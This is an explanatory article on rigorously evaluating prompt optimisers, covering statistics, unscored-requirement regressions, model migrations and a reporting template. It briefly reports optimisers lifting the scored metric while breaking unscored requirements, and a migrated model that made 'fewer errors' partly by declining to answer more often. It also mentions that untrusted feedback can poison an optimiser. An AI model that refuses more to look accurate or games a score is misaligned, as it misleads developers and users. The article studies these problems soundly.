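When researchers compare two optimisers, they should give both the same draws so that they can compare them run by run. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this with two designs for an agent that moves around a grid, training both on the same 30 seeds and analysing the differences.

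*A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) tested GEPA with five seeds, redrawing the training, selection and test sets for each. A small Qwen model decided from titles and abstracts which of 1,194 papers belonged in a review of software defect prediction. Before optimisation, accuracy averaged 78.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. After optimisation with the best of four budgets, it averaged 79.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The starting prompt's score varied little across the splits, so most of the larger spread must come from the optimisation.

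F1 rose by an average of 0.008 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Adjusted for the small number of runs, the 95% interval is −0.002 to 0.018, so the gain could be zero. The average probably also overstates the gain slightly, because this budget did best of the four. Susnjak describes the changes as modest and doesn't claim that GEPA helps in general.

### How many runs and how many items

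To plan a test, write the gain of run $r$ on item $i$ as

$$d_{ri}=\Delta+a_r+b_i+e_{ri}$$

where $\Delta$ is the optimiser's average gain, $a_r$ is how far run $r$'s prompt is above or below that average, $b_i$ is an effect of the item that is the same for every run, and $e_{ri}$ is everything else. If these effects are independent, the average over $R$ runs and $n$ items has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rn}$$

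Let $v=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2$ be the variance per item for a single run. If all runs share the item effects, so that $\sigma_e^2$ is close to zero, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{v}{n}$$

The table uses a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and a variance of 0.15 per item. The last three columns are in points.

| Runs | Items | Error from runs | Error from items | Standard error |
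|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Here, testing on five times as many items reduces the error more than doing four times as many runs, and it can take far fewer calls. A TextGrad run on GSM8K takes about 4,000 calls, so 20 runs tested on 200 items would take about 85,000 calls in all, while five runs tested on 1,000 items would take about 26,000. But adding items can't bring the error below 2.2 points with five runs, and adding runs can't bring it below 2.7 points with 200 items.

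Assuming shared item effects is cautious, because the first row's standard error would be 3.1 instead of 3.5 if half of $v$ were specific to each run.

Whether variation between runs or the choice of test items causes more error depends on the experiment. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested one vision model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on the five tasks it measured. It warns against using these figures to compare models, because every seed had the same test items and the choice of items matters more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the training itself and found that variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error in a 1,000-item test.

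Whether to include the item term also depends on the claim. It belongs in the calculation if the claim is about new questions, but a claim about these exact questions needs only the random variation in the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these two targets generalised accuracy and benchmark accuracy respectively, and advises evaluators to say which one they mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation.

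### Why five runs may not be enough

The multiplier 1.96 applies when the researcher knows the true standard deviation. An estimate from a few runs can easily be much too small. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. If the results follow a bell curve, an interval that uses 1.96 contains the true average only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

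The bootstrap, which redraws the results at random to see how much the average moves, does not solve the problem, because three runs allow only ten different redraws. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, recommends t-intervals for small samples of roughly bell-shaped data, and says that anyone using the bootstrap should redraw whole runs instead of the observations inside them. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the methods on scores for how accurately models outline structures in medical images. With ten cases, t-intervals contained the true mean significantly more often than any of three bootstrap methods, but the advantage faded in larger samples.

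A t-interval over runs that share their test items still leaves out the error from the items. A simple way to include both is

$$\bar d\pm t_{R-1}\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{runs}}^2}{R}+\frac{s_{\text{items}}^2}{n}}$$

where $s_{\text{runs}}$ is the standard deviation of the runs' gains, and $s_{\text{items}}$ is the standard deviation across items of the gain averaged over runs. With five runs and 200 items, the example gives an interval of about ±10 points. This is on the cautious side, because the error from the items doesn't need such a large multiplier. A more exact calculation gives about ±7, which is still more than many optimisers gain.

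Ignoring variation between runs makes the interval much less reliable. With one run and the same figures, an interval based only on the 200 items would contain the optimiser's average gain 65% of the time.

Five runs are a reasonable minimum, because the multiplier used to calculate a confidence interval falls steeply up to that point, but they don't guarantee a reliable answer. They measure the spread only roughly, and even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents by trial and error, each run after the fifth narrowed the intervals only slightly on most tasks. On two tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to agree.

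### Requirements that the score ignores

A prompt can pass all these tests and still break the software that depends on it, because the score usually covers only some of what the prompt requires. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on two question-answering tasks and an instruction-following test. On the question-answering tasks, the starting prompt required the model to reply with only a JSON object (a standard data format), keep answers under about 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" when the text didn't contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the model also had to cite its sources. The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt, but their score measured only whether the answer was right.

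Han and Kim wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main runs. For each test item, they counted a new violation if only the starting prompt met a requirement, and a repair if only the optimised prompt did. Net regression is new violations minus repairs, divided by the total number of items. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, with a limit of 200 tokens per reply.

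All three optimisers caused regressions under the criteria set in advance. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, while net regression on citations was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. It looked as if the optimisers had improved accuracy by making citations worse.

Of 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were in replies that contained no readable JSON object. Every unreadable reply was exactly 200 tokens long, which was the output limit. The new prompts had led the model to reason before it wrote the object, so many replies reached the limit before the answer. Han and Kim then tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

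| HotpotQA prompt | Accuracy, 200 tokens | No readable answer, 200 tokens | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 25.7% |

With the higher limit, every reply was readable, and net regression on citations, length and unanswerable questions was below 1 point. MIPROv2 went from the lowest accuracy of the three optimisers to the highest. The remaining problem was the reasoning before the JSON object. A tolerant program can skip it, but a strict one would reject the whole reply. Over 90% of the starting prompt's replies also broke the strict format rule, mostly by wrapping the object in code marks that a program can easily remove.

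Two simple safeguards didn't solve the problem. The first rejected any prompt with a net regression on the selection examples. On HotpotQA it rejected every optimised prompt, so the whole gain was lost. The second scored any answer that broke a requirement as zero. GEPA and TextGrad then produced valid JSON much more often, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its question-answering runs.

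The experiment can't rule out smaller side effects. It had three runs for each optimiser and task, and Han and Kim estimate that they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. Each run had at most 500 answers from Haiku and tried between one and ten prompts, far fewer than the optimisers normally try. The large effects all came from HotpotQA. The analysis of reply length was not part of the original plan, though the test with the higher limit strongly supports it.

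The study also had no fixed-prompt baseline. A handwritten prompt that asked for brief reasoning before the JSON object might have produced much of the same gain. The most useful lesson for a developer is to run the test with the real length limit and the program that will read the replies, and to count unreadable and cut-off replies separately from wrong answers.

### Reading the prompt and checking subgroups

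Reading the final prompt takes a few minutes and can reveal rules that came from a single question, or instructions that contradict each other. Checking that the original requirements are still there isn't enough. In Han and Kim's experiment, the key phrase of a requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases, and 27 of those 61 still had regressions.

An optimised prompt also needs checking against any limits on what the optimiser could change. *APO-DD* (2026) describes an optimiser for prompts that separate overlapping conversations. In one setting it was allowed to change only how the prompt presents the chat, but the resulting prompt included task instructions anyway. Susnjak's protocol fixes the criteria for including a paper and lets GEPA rewrite only the guidance around them. The criteria cover studies that predict software defects, but one optimised prompt tells the model to include studies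 that predict "change-proneness" (how likely code is to change) too. That guidance arguably widens the criteria, even though their wording is unchanged.

The source of the feedback matters as well, because feedback from untrusted sources can corrupt an optimiser, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

An average gain can hide losses in particular groups of items. On the chess puzzles, GEPA's prompts raised Qwen3.8 27B's accuracy from 8.5% to 10.4% overall, but lowered it by 0.8 points on puzzles rated between 1400 and 1600. That loss may be noise, because if the 559 puzzles were spread evenly over the twelve rating bands, 0.8 points would be about one attempt in 140. With a variance of 0.15 per item, a group of 50 items has a standard error of 5.5 points. A developer should therefore choose a few important groups in advance, such as a language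 or a type of customer request, and collect enough items for each.

The test also has to resemble the real use. Lesort and colleagues had three models play short games against a chess engine with their original and optimised prompts. The models had solved significantly more puzzles with the optimised prompts, but the average quality of their moves in these games did not improve significantly.

### Retesting when the model changes

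A prompt that works well with one model may not work well with another. Lesort and colleagues tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on that model, but it lowered accuracy on five of seven others. The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a much weaker model, raised accuracy on all seven models it was tested on.

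*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tested prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 on two other models. The optimised prompts usually still beat the starting prompts, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse. With APO-DD, some prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B also did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma 4 12B.

Optimising a prompt again after a change of model doesn't always help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Prompts from MIPROv2 made fewer errors on the basic test set, but partly because the model declined to answer more often. On HotpotQA, they were less accurate, and the old prompt worked surprisingly well. After changing models, a developer should test the old optimised prompt, the fixed-prompt baseline and any newly optimised prompt side by side.

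Many developers probably don't revise their prompts when they switch models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replace models that providers withdraw. In applications that only send prompts to a model, the typical change affected two files and six lines, which leaves little room for a revised prompt. Across all the applications, 94% of the changes involved editing source code, because the model's name was written into it.

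Some changes to LLM APIs come without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to 189 API services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token. They compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only large, unusual jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI.

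No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but it costs only about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is a good way to detect when a fuller test is needed. It requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for similarly cheap tests for users with only black-box access to a model.

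The fuller test should use a fixed set of items. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes. The aim is to catch broken requirements while allowing the wording to vary. The old model may become unavailable, so the developer needs to save its answers to these items beforehand.

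In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass at least 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and have no security violations. They tried the approach by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. A database function that had passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 failed one the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but ordinary variation in the model's replies could also explain the failure.

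The same uncertainty affects strict pass marks. A prompt that follows the format 99.5% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 100 tests, so requiring a perfect score would often reject a good system. But a perfect score in 100 tests is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that how to set them is an open problem.

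### A reporting template

The table lists what a report on an optimised prompt or an optimiser should contain, and how the checklist in Susnjak's protocol compares.

| Item | What to report | Susnjak's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Dated names of the executor, evaluator and optimiser models, and the dates of the calls | Includes model names |
| Settings | Temperatures, length limits, software versions and seeds | Includes seeds and software |
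| Splits | Size and contents of the training, selection and held-out sets, and whether each run redraws them | Includes sizes |
| Scoring | The scoring code, and the share of unreadable and cut-off replies | Includes the code |
| Budget | Calls, tokens and cost per run | Not included |
| Runs | The number of runs and the result of each | Not included, apart from the seeds |
| Failed runs | Runs that crashed, returned the starting prompt or ended worse than it | Not included |
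| Scores | Selection and held-out scores for the starting prompt, the baseline and every final prompt | Includes evaluation results and baselines |
| Uncertainty | The spread between runs, and an interval that covers both runs and items | Not included |
| Logs | Every candidate prompt with its scores, the final prompt and the individual answers | Includes the saved final prompt |

Beyond the protocol's checklist, Susnjak asks users to record the budget, costs, individual predictions and which examples are in each split. Susnjak also reports standard deviations over five runs. The experiment's logs lacked the exact token costs, which shows why a program should save them from the start.

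Unlike the template, the protocol also has the user load the saved optimised prompt into a fresh copy of the program and check that it gives the same predictions on the test examples. This catches prompts that the software saved incompletely or loads with different settings.

Susnjak's checklist differs mainly in its purpose, which is to let other people inspect and reuse the result. A single lucky run, or an optimiser whose failed runs nobody reported, could still get "yes" in every row. The rows here on runs, failures and uncertainty are meant to let a reader also judge whether the gain is real and likely to happen again.
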